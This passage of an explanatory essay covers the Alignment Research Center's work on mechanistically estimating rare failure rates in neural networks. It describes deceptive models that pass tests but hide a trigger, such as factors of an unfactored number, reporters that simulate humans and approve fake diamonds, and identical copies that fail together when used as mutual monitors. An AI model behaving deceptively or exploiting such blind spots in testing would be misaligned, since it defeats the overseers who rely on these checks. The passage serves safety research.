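in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the accuracy that 1/ε² random samples would give. The averages are over randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply state the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main idea is that the estimate never relies on assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked, out of 2^n possible inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n unless the explanation included a reason to expect the same output elsewhere. This matters for deceptive models, whose good behavior on tests is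 poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

An estimator could match sampling and still fail to detect very rare failures. If the true failure rate is 10^-18 and the compute budget allows a million samples, the inequality permits a typical error of 10^-12, which is a million times the failure rate, so even an estimator that always answered 0 would satisfy it. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling when the network is trained, because trained networks have so much structure to exploit.

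### Averaging over training runs

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm runs alongside training, with the same random seed, and builds the explanation. This algorithm may take about as long as training does, which would roughly double the total computation. The estimator's error now has to be small on average over both the questions and the training seeds.

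ARC's own research thus uses a probability over training runs, but to judge the estimator's accuracy rather than the models' safety. An average over training runs can hide a rare bad model. Suppose one seed in a million gives a model that fails on half of all inputs, while every other model fails on one input in 10,000. The average variance is then about 10^-4, so an estimator with a budget equal to 100 samples is allowed an average squared error of 10^-6. An estimator that gives the right rate for every ordinary model but reports almost no failures for the bad one has an average squared error of only 2.5 × 10^-7. It meets the standard, even though 100 random tests of the bad model would almost certainly have revealed about 50 failures.

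ARC has proved results mostly for random networks so far. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate a random network's average output without running the network on any input. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs, calculates the means and correlations of the signals in the first layer, uses these to calculate the ones in the second, and continues to the output. It was about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, but with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

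The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30 percent. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always give an estimate of zero. Developers could also calculate how the estimate would change with the network's weights, and train the network to lower it. This could make a rare but dangerous event less likely even if it never came up in ordinary training.

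Wu and colleagues emphasize that they fix the weights and average over inputs, whereas most theory of wide networks fixes the inputs and averages over weights. The volume P(f) is an average over weights. A developer who used an algorithm to estimate how often a given network fails would therefore not learn what share of networks are bad, and could not use that share to work out the failure rate of the one network they had trained.

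Trained networks are much harder to analyze than random ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, with each training update as a further step that ARC cannot yet handle. One idea is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The posterior is such a distribution if training finds solutions closely enough in proportion to their volume in weight space, but nobody can describe it compactly for a large network.

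The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has test cases with trained networks. The models in its *AlgZoo* are tiny, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, but they are still difficult cases. The 2026 overview of ARC's research acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type, and it describes continued failure to find one as "a huge red flag". For now, a developer could not use this work to put a limit on the failure rate of a large language model.

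### Search, selection and copies

Even a correct average error rate can mislead if the system's inputs are not a random sample. The SmartVault's planner, for example, carries out only plans that look good. Suppose one plan in 10,000 protects the diamond, and one in a million replaces it with a fake that the reporter does not detect. If the planner picks at random among the plans that look good, about 1 percent of its choices are fakes, although the reporter is wrong about only one plan in a million. On a harder task, where only one plan in 100 million protects the diamond and fakes are as common as before, 99 percent of the choices are fakes.

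A planner that chooses the best-looking plan could do even worse if fake successes can look better than real ones. The relevant failure rate is therefore the rate among the plans that the search selects. That rate can rise when a developer gives the planner more computing power or a harder task, even if the reporter stays the same.

ARC's proposed training scheme adjusts the distribution of inputs to make failures more likely, while adjusting the model to make them less likely. This helps only if the adjusted distribution gives the dangerous inputs a noticeable probability. A deceptive model might behave well until it sees the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor. Testers could not compute those factors and would almost never guess them at random. ARC hopes eventually to base the distribution partly on information the model has about the inputs it will receive, but this brings back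 the problem of finding out what information a model has.

Developers also select among training runs. Suppose each run has a 1 percent chance of producing a human simulator, and a developer trains 100 reporters and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 100 is a simulator is 63 percent. If the labels contain predictable mistakes, a simulator will tend to score highest, so the chance of keeping one rises from 1 percent to as much as 63 percent. If the score is unrelated to whether a reporter is a simulator, the chance stays at 1 percent, and if the developer can recognize simulators, the chance falls almost to zero. The correction r in the formula for bad models therefore has to cover the whole process, including which runs the developer discards.

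Selection also makes failure rates harder to estimate. *Competing with sampling* considers a training algorithm that tries many random models until it finds one whose average output is unusually far from what one would expect from its structure. An explanation built during that search could record that the model is unusual, but there may be no short way to verify this from the weights alone.

After selection, the developer may run a million copies of a single model. Because the copies are identical, either all are bad or none is. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all million copies are bad, with no good copies to notice the problem. If each copy instead had its own independent 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number of bad copies would be the same, but about 1,000 would be bad and the others might help to catch them.

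Using several reporters to check one another has the same weakness. If each is wrong about a plan with probability 1 in 1,000, three independent reporters are all wrong one time in a billion, while three copies are all wrong one time in a thousand. Reporters trained from different seeds are not fully independent either, because they share an architecture and a training set. If the human simulator has far more volume than the truthful reporter, all three will probably be human simulators and approve the same fake diamond.
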